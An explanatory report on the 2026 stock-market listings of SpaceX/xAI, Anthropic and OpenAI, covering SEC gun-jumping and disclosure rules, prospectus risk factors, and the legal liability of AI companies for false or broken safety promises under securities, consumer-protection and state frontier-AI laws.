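# AI companies' lobbying and public messaging before stock market listings: disclosure rules, safety promises and accountability

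## What is an IPO, and why does it matter what an AI company says before one?

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before it, only founders, employees and a limited number of investors own the company. Afterwards, the shares trade on an exchange such as the Nasdaq, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and the company must publish its accounts every quarter. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees share sales, reviews the offering documents.

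In 2026 two companies that build advanced AI held the two largest IPOs to date. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, raised $75 billion in June, shortly after merging with his AI developer, xAI. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) described the listing as the first of three giant AI listings expected that year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke SpaceX's record in November. The third company, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, has started the process but has not yet sold shares to the public.

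Unlike most companies that go public, AI companies warn that their own line of business could endanger the world. They discuss that danger with potential investors, with policymakers deciding whether to regulate them, and with the public, who will have to live with the technology. A company has the most to gain from being believed in the months before an IPO, when investors have not yet paid for its shares.

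### How a company goes public

A young company raises money in private rounds by selling new shares to venture capital firms, investment funds and business partners. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in its "Series H" round at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new cash, which gave the new investors a little under 7 percent of the company. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Large cloud companies had already committed about $15 billion of the total, including $5 billion from Amazon. Investors on this scale can ask to see a company's books before they pay, but the public got a press release, which reported sales running at more than $47 billion a year and included praise from a partner or founder at each of the four lead investors.

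Four days later, on June 1, Anthropic (2026) published a notice of a few sentences in a very different tone. Anthropic said it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, that this gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. The notice gives little detail because securities law limits what a company may say at this point. A company must file a registration statement, on a form called S-1, with the SEC before an IPO. If it first submits a confidential draft, the SEC's staff can read and question the draft, and the company can correct it, before competitors or the public see it. The company can still decide not to go public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* estimated at the time that Anthropic could be trading by mid-August if it kept to SpaceX's pace, but it took until November.

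OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and it has not publicly moved past this step. It made the announcement because it expected the news to leak (Telecompaper, *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*). It had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less keen than it had hoped. By December 1 it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and planned to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).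 A week later its president, Greg Brockman, called 2027 "most likely" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*). The public cannot read the draft, in which OpenAI describes its finances and risks to the SEC.

Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement on October 26. The main part of such a document is the prospectus, the legally required description of the company and its shares. It contains the accounts, an explanation of who controls the company, and a long list of "risk factors", which are things that could harm the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the price and number of shares blank, and its cover warned that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The cover also stated that neither the SEC nor any other regulator had approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus",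 and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff ask questions and demand fuller answers, but they do not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, which is the responsibility of the company and its advisers.

A company then amends the document, usually several times, and the amendments can add important information. Anthropic filed its S-1 only 26 days after its third quarter ended, without full results for the quarter, and some people accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, rejected the charge in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that 26 days is too short to prepare full figures to the standard of an S-1 and that they would probably appear in the next amendment. The next amendment, on November 2, added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, slower growth and a return to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed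 and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Before that, the figure in circulation was an "adjusted" operating margin of 11 percent, which Mowshowitz took from Bloomberg and which left out some costs. An investor who read only the first version would have missed the loss. Anthropic was still filing changes on November 17, the day before it set the price, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

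The next step is the road show, a series of presentations in which executives pitch the company to investors themselves. Anthropic began its road show on November 10, with an expected price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). In the road show video, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of the chance to "create an age of miracles" and said that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

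During the road show the underwriters collect orders. These are the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors; Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the group for Anthropic. When they know how much demand there is, they and the company settle the price. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83, above the planned range, and enlarged the offering as well. The SEC declared the registration statement "effective" the same day, and only from that moment could anyone legally complete a sale. The terms moved quickly over ten days:

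| | Road show opens, November 10 | Pricing, November 18 | Closing, November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

Press reports give different sums for the same IPO depending on which shares they count. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) compared SpaceX's $75 billion with $81.3 billion for Anthropic, which was the figure at pricing. The underwriters also used their full option to buy a further 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion of this, before fees, and that the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia,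 also bought $26 billion of shares without ordinary voting rights in a private sale at the same price, bringing the combined total to $119.5 billion. SpaceX raised its $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97, 17 percent above the IPO price of $83 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The gain of about $14 a share went to investors who had bought at the IPO price, not to Anthropic. The chance of such a gain is one reason investors compete to buy into a popular IPO. Once trading begins, the share price moves with news about the company, including news about safety.

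### Who is listening

A company's widest audience is the public, including customers, workers, voters and people who live near data centers. Those who feel misled can stop paying for the product, complain to a consumer protection agency or a state attorney general, talk to a journalist, or vote for a candidate who wants tougher rules. Few could win a lawsuit over a broken safety promise, because they would normally have to show that it harmed them in particular.

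Investors have more effective ways to respond. They can sell their shares, and if a prospectus was false or misleading about something important, people who bought the shares can sue to recover their losses. The SEC can also bring a case. Shareholders can vote too, but their votes have limited influence at these companies. Under Anthropic's S-1, a company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and Musk kept control of SpaceX.

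Lawmakers can call executives to a hearing, demand documents and change the law, and knowingly lying to them is a federal crime. Their decisions also affect the share price. When Anthropic submitted its draft, Axios listed several ideas then being discussed in Washington: an executive order that might require AI companies to share new models with the government before release, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's tax on data centers. Any of these could have changed the value of Anthropic's shares.

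An AI company's public audience overlaps with its potential investors. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its IPO shares for retail investors, meaning private individuals who invest their own money. At the offer price, those shares could be worth about $16 billion. These investors are more likely to have seen Amodei on television than to have read the risk factors, so an interview meant for the public can also help sell shares.

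Lawmakers and investors still have different interests, which gives a company a reason to stress restraint to lawmakers and growth to investors. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its S-1 states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. That may reassure a senator, but Axios thought it could lead some investors to value the shares lower, since the company might one day give up profit to honor its duty. Because a prospectus is public, a senator's staff can read it as easily as a fund manager can, which gives some protection against inconsistent messages.

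News reports often conflate three activities: public messaging, lobbying and election spending. Public messaging is what a company says openly, in blog posts, interviews, advertisements and essays by its chief executive. Lobbying is contact with officials, and the work behind it, meant to influence law or policy. Much of it happens in meetings, and outsiders learn only what disclosure law makes public. Election spending is an attempt to influence who holds office. In the United States, much of it passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. All three activities are legal. But a company could call for regulation in a blog post, ask a committee's staff to weaken the bill, and pay for advertisements against the bill's sponsor, and someone who read only the blog post would not know about the lobbying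 or the advertisements.

### What it means to hold a company to its word

Public accountability here means that outsiders can find out what a company promised, check whether the company did it, and penalize it if it did not. All three conditions are necessary. A lobbyist's assurance in a private meeting fails the first, since nobody outside the room knows of it. On the morning of the first trade, Amodei said, "The goal is to make the whole industry better", as CBS News reported. That statement was public, but it names no action and no date, so nobody could ever show that Anthropic had broken it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will also let outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its rivals do the same, and that promise can be checked because it names a specific action.

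Going public puts a company's statements into a dated document for which the company is legally liable, and regular reports follow. It does much less to get safety promises checked, because auditors examine a company's accounts and have no general duty to examine its safety work. The consequences of breaking a safety promise are harder to predict. Investors may drive down the share price when they dislike what a company does, but some may be pleased if breaking the promise brings a product out sooner.

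The main question about the AI listings of 2026 is therefore whether each company told the public, investors and lawmakers the same thing and then acted on it. Early readers of Anthropic's prospectus questioned whether the company had told all three the same thing. Mowshowitz thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing has little on the risks to people other than investors.

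Chakravorti objects partly to the prospectus as a form. It exists to tell buyers what could happen to their money, so Chakravorti asks for a second document about the risks to the public. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to dismiss, since a danger grave enough to warn the world about would presumably hurt shareholders too. Still, a difference in emphasis between a prospectus and an essay proves little. It would be stronger evidence if a company made two statements that cannot both be true, or firmly promised one audience something it described to another only as a vague hope.

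## What may a company say, and what must it disclose, before it sells shares to the public?

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 limits how a company may promote its shares around an IPO. Congress wanted people to decide whether to buy after reading a prospectus, for which the company is legally liable, rather than on the basis of a sales pitch. Promoting the shares too early is known as gun-jumping. The company may still advertise its products, publish research and lobby. But an AI company's ordinary public statements are hard to separate from promotion of its shares, because a chief executive who tells Congress that AI will soon transform the economy is also telling investors that the company has a very powerful product to sell.

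### The three periods of an offering

In the first period, which lasts until the company publicly files its registration statement, Section 5(c) forbids any written or spoken offer of the shares. *Loose Lips Sink Ships (and IPOs)*, a guide for executives by Hamilton & Associates Law Group, advises them to be careful about what they say from the day they hire underwriters at the latest, and to avoid all talk of a possible IPO even before that.

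The second period runs from the public filing until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. During this period, the company may make spoken offers, including in live presentations and live webcasts. Written offers require a prospectus with a price range, and on-demand recordings, broadcasts and most emails count as written. The company can complete sales only in the third period, after the registration statement takes effect. For 25 days after the offering date, dealers who sell the shares must still supply a prospectus, and companies usually stay careful about what they say until those days are over.

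| | Before public filing | Between filing and effectiveness | After effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dates in 2026 | Until October 26 | October 26 to November 18 | From November 18 (the 25 days end about December 13) |
| Spoken offers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written offers | No | Only with a prospectus that gives a price range | Yes, with the final prospectus |
| Completed sales | No | No | Yes |

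If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can make it wait out a "cooling-off" period, and buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold $93.5 billion of shares, so even a small chance of having to refund buyers would have worried its lawyers.

Most arguments about gun-jumping are about what counts as an "offer". Pillsbury's *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters* explains that the SEC and the courts include any statement meant to raise interest in a planned offering or in the company itself. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, this can include optimistic remarks about how fast a company or its industry is growing, and executives should avoid even saying that they expect growth to continue. On that reading, much of what AI executives normally say in public would be risky during an IPO, so companies depend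 on a set of exceptions.

### The exceptions

Rule 135 lets a company announce that it plans an offering, as long as it gives little more than its name and the basic terms. Anthropic cited the rule in its short notice of June 1. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of staff answers, confirms that a company may publish such a notice after submitting a confidential draft. However, publicity about the offering may affect whether the SEC can withhold the draft from someone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. A company must file publicly before it can make the slightly fuller announcement that Rule 134 allows.

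Under Rule 163A, a statement made more than 30 days before the public filing generally does not count as an offer, provided it does not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop anyone from distributing it again during the 30 days before the filing. The rule protects the company and people who speak for it, but not its underwriters. Interviews are a common risk, because the company can lose the protection if an executive talks to a magazine 40 days before the filing and the article comes out 20 days before it.

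In the 30 days before the filing, and after it, a company can rely on Rule 169, which protects factual business information of a kind that it regularly releases. The company must release the information in its usual way, through the usual people, and aim it at customers or suppliers rather than investors. The rule does not cover forecasts or any mention of the offering.

Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a blog post by a former stock salesman with money in Anthropic, gives the example of Anthropic's August 17 disclosure that its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Anthropic gave no forecast and did not mention the IPO, and the post says the disclosure fitted the rules for factual business information precisely. That is debatable, since a revenue figure interests investors at least as much as customers. The question hardly matters here, because the disclosure came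 70 days before the public filing and Anthropic could probably have relied on Rule 163A instead.

Rule 163B lets any company ask large institutional investors, but not the general public, whether they might buy its shares, either before or after it files for the offering. The SEC adopted the rule in *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019), and it took effect that December. The SEC may ask for copies of any written material, but the company does not have to publish it. The SEC staff's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) states that, for emerging growth companies (newer companies with revenue below about $1.2 billion), such talks do not count as a road show and so do not force an early public filing. A company can therefore spend months discussing its shares with investment funds while telling the public almost nothing about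 them. If it describes its safety plans differently in those meetings, outsiders will probably not find out.

After the public filing, Rule 433 allows sales material beyond the prospectus, such as a website, a slide deck or an email. The SEC calls this material a "free writing prospectus". In an IPO, the company generally has to supply the prospectus with the material, often through a link, and file the material with the SEC. The material carries the same legal liability as the prospectus.

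SpaceX used this rule extensively. One filing, its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), contained screenshots of its IPO website, its road show slides and a clip posted on X that the company labeled a "hype video". A second filing was for its sale to private investors in Britain. The pitch to individuals also included a 17-minute video by its finance chief, and the company was reportedly setting aside up to 30 percent of the shares for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Sells Rocket Business Hype in 17-Minute Video Pitch* (2026). Anthropic also opened an IPO website, with a letter from the founders and an eleven-part road show video. One part was about "frontier and safety research", and three featured corporate customers.

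### When executives said too much

The SEC introduced Rules 163A, 169 and 433 in 2005, a year after two embarrassing episodes, one of which involved Google. In April 2004, a week before Google filed for its IPO, its founders gave an interview to *Playboy*. The magazine published it in August, just before Google was due to price its shares. Dakin Campbell of The Information recounts that lawyers and bankers panicked, fearing that the SEC would delay the sale. To satisfy the agency, Google printed the whole interview in an amended prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said. It also warned buyers that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview had violated securities law. Google went public in August.

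Salesforce, a business software company, had fared worse that spring. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, let a *New York Times* reporter follow him around while the IPO was pending, and the paper ran the profile in May. The SEC made the company wait, and the listing slipped to late June. The shares still rose more than 50 percent on their first day.

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers online, got into trouble twice in 2011 over statements made before its shares started trading that November. Soon after the company publicly filed, its chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, told Bloomberg that it would be "wildly profitable", although it had lost more than $400 million the year before. In August the press obtained a long email to staff in which Groupon's chief executive, Andrew Mason, defended the company's finances. The SEC's staff raised questions, and Groupon warned investors in later versions of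 the prospectus not to rely on such statements.

The SEC did not take any of the three companies to court over these statements. It made them publish information, correct it or wait to sell shares. These measures hurt a company in a hurry to sell but do little to change an impression investors have already formed.

SpaceX's listing suggests that the SEC has since become more relaxed. In May 2026 Musk posted details on X of a business deal with Anthropic, including that it guaranteed SpaceX only 180 days of revenue. The prospectus did not mention this, and SpaceX had to add it. On June 4 SpaceX streamed an interview of Musk by the head of JPMorgan Chase, one of its underwriters, in front of hundreds of the bank's wealthy clients. Renée Jones, a law professor who once ran the SEC division that reviews prospectuses, told The Information that companies are generally "very cautious" at this stage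 because the rules are strict. Campbell thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might now test the rules in the same way. SpaceX's offering went ahead, but outsiders could not tell whether SEC staff had objected, because the agency's letters to the company were not yet public.

### Did the rules cover Amodei's September essay?

Amodei published an essay on AI policy on September 12, 2026, 103 days after Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 and 44 days before it filed the S-1 publicly. The company's IPO plans were already public, so the essay is a useful test of how the law treats a safety message. Neither the SEC nor any court has found that the essay broke a rule, and securities lawyers do not seem to have published opinions on it.

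Under the SEC staff's answers, submitting a confidential draft is not a "filing" for the purposes of Section 5(c). Anthropic was therefore still in the strictest period in September, when any public offer would have been illegal. But the 30 days in Rule 163A also run back from the public filing on October 26, not from the draft in June. Statements made up to September 25 were early enough, and the essay appeared 13 days before that cutoff.

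Rule 163A would protect the essay only if, besides meeting the date condition, it did not refer to the offering and Anthropic took reasonable steps to prevent its further distribution after September 25. It is unclear what those steps would be for an essay that stays on a public website. A new interview about the essay in October would have needed a separate justification.

If the exception did not apply, someone would still have to show that the essay was an offer. A critic could argue that it meets the broad definition, because an essay about the enormous power of AI could make people more interested in owning an AI company. But the purpose of a policy essay is to win support for certain rules, not to sell shares. It also helps the company that Amodei had been publishing long essays about AI since 2024. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, the danger lies in a change of volume,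 tone or content that coincides with the offering.

Rule 169 would not suit the essay well, because policy essays are full of opinions and forecasts. But a statement that falls outside one exception is not automatically an offer. Under the text of Rule 163A, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 230.163A*, a company that relies on the rule can also claim any other exemption. Rule 163A probably covered the essay, and even without it, a gun-jumping claim would have been hard to win.

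Outsiders could tell only afterwards whether Rule 163A covered the essay. In early September some observers expected the S-1 within days. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculated that the road show could start as early as September 23 if Anthropic filed publicly on September 8. Financial Samurai wrongly concluded that Anthropic was already inside the 30 days before filing and had lost the rule's protection. But if Anthropic had filed on or before October 12, the rule would not have covered the essay. A company picks its filing date, so it can bring a past statement under the rule by waiting. There is no sign that Anthropic delayed its filing for this reason.

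SEC staff publish their correspondence about an offering no earlier than 20 business days after it takes effect, so the letters about Anthropic's offering could appear from about December 17. They should show whether the staff asked about the essay. OpenAI is still in the first period. If it lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, some of what its executives say this winter could fall within 30 days of its filing, the date of which only OpenAI can know.

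### Fifteen days to read the prospectus

A company that uses confidential review must publicly file its registration statement at least 15 days before its road show. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and, as Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reports, set its price range and began its road show on November 10, exactly 15 days later. SpaceX also waited the minimum, filing publicly on May 20 and starting its road show on June 4. This is legal, but it gives the public little time to study the filing. Anthropic first sent its draft to the SEC 147 days before it made the S-1 public, and it disclosed its third-quarter loss only eight days before the road show.

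But when the company files publicly, the same rule requires it to publish its first confidential draft and every amendment to that draft. Outsiders can then compare Anthropic's June draft with its October S-1 to see whether a warning about AI became stronger or weaker during the SEC's review.

### What a prospectus must contain about risk

Regulation S-K is the SEC's rulebook for the content of these documents. Its Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. The company must group them under clear headings, explain how each could affect it, and put generic risks at the end. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

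Item 105 sets no maximum length, and lawyers have good reason to add warnings because investors may sue over an omitted risk. Anthropic's risk factors came to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic's section filled more than 90 pages and included "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic also warned there that shareholders might find it hard to replace its directors.

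The length of a risk disclosure is a poor guide to how seriously a company treats the danger. Mowshowitz noticed that the S-1 mentions the risk of extinction only briefly, and without naming anyone who would cause it. Item 105 does not require more detail, such as an estimate of how likely a disaster is or an explanation of how the company would prevent one. SEC staff also tend to object when companies soften their risk factors with reassurances, so that part of a prospectus is unlikely to give a balanced account of dangers and safeguards.

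No item in Regulation S-K specifically requires an AI company to disclose its safety test results, its record of dangerous incidents or its spending on safety research. The company must disclose this information only if it is material to investors, or if omitting it would make another statement in the offering document misleading. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to promptly report material cybersecurity incidents, but it has no equivalent rule for AI models that behave dangerously.

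The SEC also does not require a company to disclose its political donations, which bills it lobbies on, or how much it spends on lobbying. Since late 2015, Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the agency from finalizing a rule on political contributions. A company must still warn investors about political trouble that could materially hurt its business. Anthropic, for example, warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

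### Plans to loosen the rules

The SEC may soon relax several of these requirements. On May 19, 2026, it proposed two sets of changes, Registered Offering Reform and Filer Status Simplification. They would give many more companies already listed on an exchange some freedoms that only the largest established companies now have, such as making certain offers before filing. A company making its first sale would not gain these freedoms because it would not yet be listed, but Anthropic and SpaceX could benefit if they sold more shares later. The package would also lengthen the "on-ramp", the period in which newly public companies face lighter requirements. Separately, the SEC has proposed letting listed companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter.

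A week later, on May 26, SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked for ideas on reforming the gun-jumping rules. In remarks quoted in *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization* (Ervine, 2026), he called the rules a "spider web" and noted that the last major reform was more than 20 years old, and businesses now communicate very differently. He also repeated a former SEC official's question about whether the government needs to regulate offers at all, as opposed to sales. The speech is part of a wider campaign that Atkins calls "Make IPOs Great Again", which *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (Gunderson Dettmer, 2026) describes as an effort to get more companies to go public and stay public. Atkins also wants to make it easier to list without a traditional IPO (Romanek, *SEC Solicits Comments to Boldly Modernize the IPO Process*).

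The case for clearer rules is fairly strong for AI companies. When it is unclear what counts as an offer to sell shares, a cautious lawyer may tell executives to stop discussing the dangers of AI just when the public most needs to hear about them. A company willing to take more legal risk can talk freely and, judging by SpaceX, still list on time.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for investor protection, opposes the plans. It argues in a letter to the SEC, *IPO Modernization, CLL-16* (2026), that companies stay private because private investors give them all the money they need, not because regulation is too heavy. The letter cites research by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, who found that removing every regulatory cost added since 2000 would not have reversed the decline in IPOs. Anthropic's $65 billion private round in May fits Better Markets' explanation.

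The letter says gun-jumping rules stop companies from hyping their shares and ensure that all investors receive important information at the same time. Rule 163B weakens the second point because it already lets companies speak to large institutions before other investors.

Better Markets also defends quarterly reports, which the SEC has required for more than 50 years. Atkins described the proposal to make them optional as "removing the SEC's thumb from the scale". Anthropic, for example, went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss in the third. If a company reported only twice a year, investors might not learn of such a change for months.

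None of this had changed the rules by the time Anthropic listed. Public comment on the offering reforms and on gun-jumping closed on July 27, although Atkins promised to consider late letters. Hamilton & Associates Law Group noted in June that the gun-jumping reform was still only a stated intention. The firm expected the May proposals to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it will probably have to follow the existing rules too.

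## When can a company be punished for a false or broken safety promise?

US law offers several ways to punish a company for a false statement, but few for breaking a promise to the public. The main exception is a handful of new state laws on AI. Most laws against untrue statements distinguish them from broken promises. A statement is false if it was untrue when the company made it, while a promise is merely broken if the company meant it at the time and later did something else.

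### False statements in the prospectus

People who buy shares in an IPO have the strongest claim. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, and buyers usually do not need to have read the document. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with care, which is why underwriters' lawyers question a company at length before an IPO.

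Section 11 limits what buyers can recover by measuring their loss from no higher than the IPO price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Someone who bought at $97 on the first day and sold at $85 would get nothing, however false the prospectus. The company can also reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused the price to fall. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over, which gets hard once employees and early investors start selling older shares on the same exchange.

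Section 12(a)(2) of the same act covers errors in the prospectus and in the sales pitches around it, including what executives say at a road show. A buyer can return the shares for a refund with interest, or claim damages after selling them. The seller has a defense if it did not know about the error and could not have found it with reasonable care.

### False statements to investors anywhere else

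Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, bans false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling any security. It applies to private funding rounds as well as listed shares, and a company can break it in an interview or a blog post. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that a drug company's advertisements in medical journals could support a claim by shareholders, since market professionals may rely on such material to judge a company. A lawyer could make the same argument about other technical material, such as the safety report that an AI company publishes with a new model.

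This claim is much harder to win than one under Section 11. Investors must prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. Since 1995 they have also had to set out facts that point strongly to intent before they can demand the company's internal documents. That is a serious obstacle when the evidence of what executives knew about a failed safety test is on the company's servers. For widely traded shares, courts presume that investors relied on public statements because the market price reflects them, but an investor in a private round has to prove reliance directly.

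Only people who bought or sold the securities can sue under the rule. It gives no claim to someone who took a job at the company, or dropped their opposition to its data center, because they trusted a safety promise.

The SEC can sue without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, and it can bring some fraud charges for carelessness alone. The Justice Department can prosecute willful violations, which carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

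### False statements to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against "deceptive" business practices. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but it does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. It has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. But consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, and the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offense. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers.

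One FTC case involved something close to a safety claim about AI. Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, and the FTC accused it of overstating what the scanners could detect. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Under the 2024 settlement, Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

State attorneys general can do more. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges can count each misleading leaflet or advertisement as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading patients and doctors about the dangers of its pelvic mesh implants. That case concerned safety claims about a product, and the total is far larger than any penalty in the new AI laws.

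An AI company could defend its statements about AI risk as political speech protected by the First Amendment, but the California Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered critics of its overseas factories with press releases and letters. The court treated Nike's factual claims about its own operations as commercial speech, even though they were part of a public debate. By that reasoning, the First Amendment protects an AI company's opinion about what Congress should do, but may not protect a false statement about its own testing in the same essay.

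### State laws on frontier AI

Three states have passed laws on what AI companies may say about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same two bans in almost the same words.

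| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (duty to have a framework from 2028) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
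| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" the risks | "In detail" how the company "handles" them | How the company "approaches" the risks |

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in the share price does not count toward the $1 billion. False claims about smaller dangers, such as a chatbot's effect on a teenager, fall under other laws.

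Within that field, the bans apply to statements in a prospectus, a television interview or a Senate hearing, and the state does not have to show that anyone lost money. Their wording also covers a company that knowingly exaggerates the danger, perhaps to make its product sound more powerful. The exception for honest mistakes applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely but carelessly and wrongly says that a model passed its tests could therefore violate the bans, whereas Rule 10b-5 requires at least recklessness.

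These laws also make it an offense for a large developer to break its own framework. If a company promises a test in its framework and then skips it, the state can seek a penalty even if the company intended to run the test when it made the promise. None of the investor protection laws does this. However, the company writes the framework itself and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

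The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, it equals about eight minutes of sales. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was going through the legislature. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but they face no fine because the penalty clause covers only large ones.

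Proving a violation may become easier in Illinois, where large developers must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind in any state. Elsewhere, an attorney general must rely on investigators, whistleblowers and what the company publishes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February that his office was building an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

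### How courts read a safety statement

Whichever law applies, the outcome may depend on the exact words the company used. Judges dismiss many investor lawsuits because the statement was too vague to count as a fact. They call such statements puffery and reason that no sensible investor relies on a company's praise of itself. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim over the health insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to integrity and to following the rules because they were too generic.

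Materiality is a separate requirement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and its size. Under that test, even a small chance of an AI disaster could be material, because the loss would be so large. But investors would still have to identify a false or misleading statement the company made about it.

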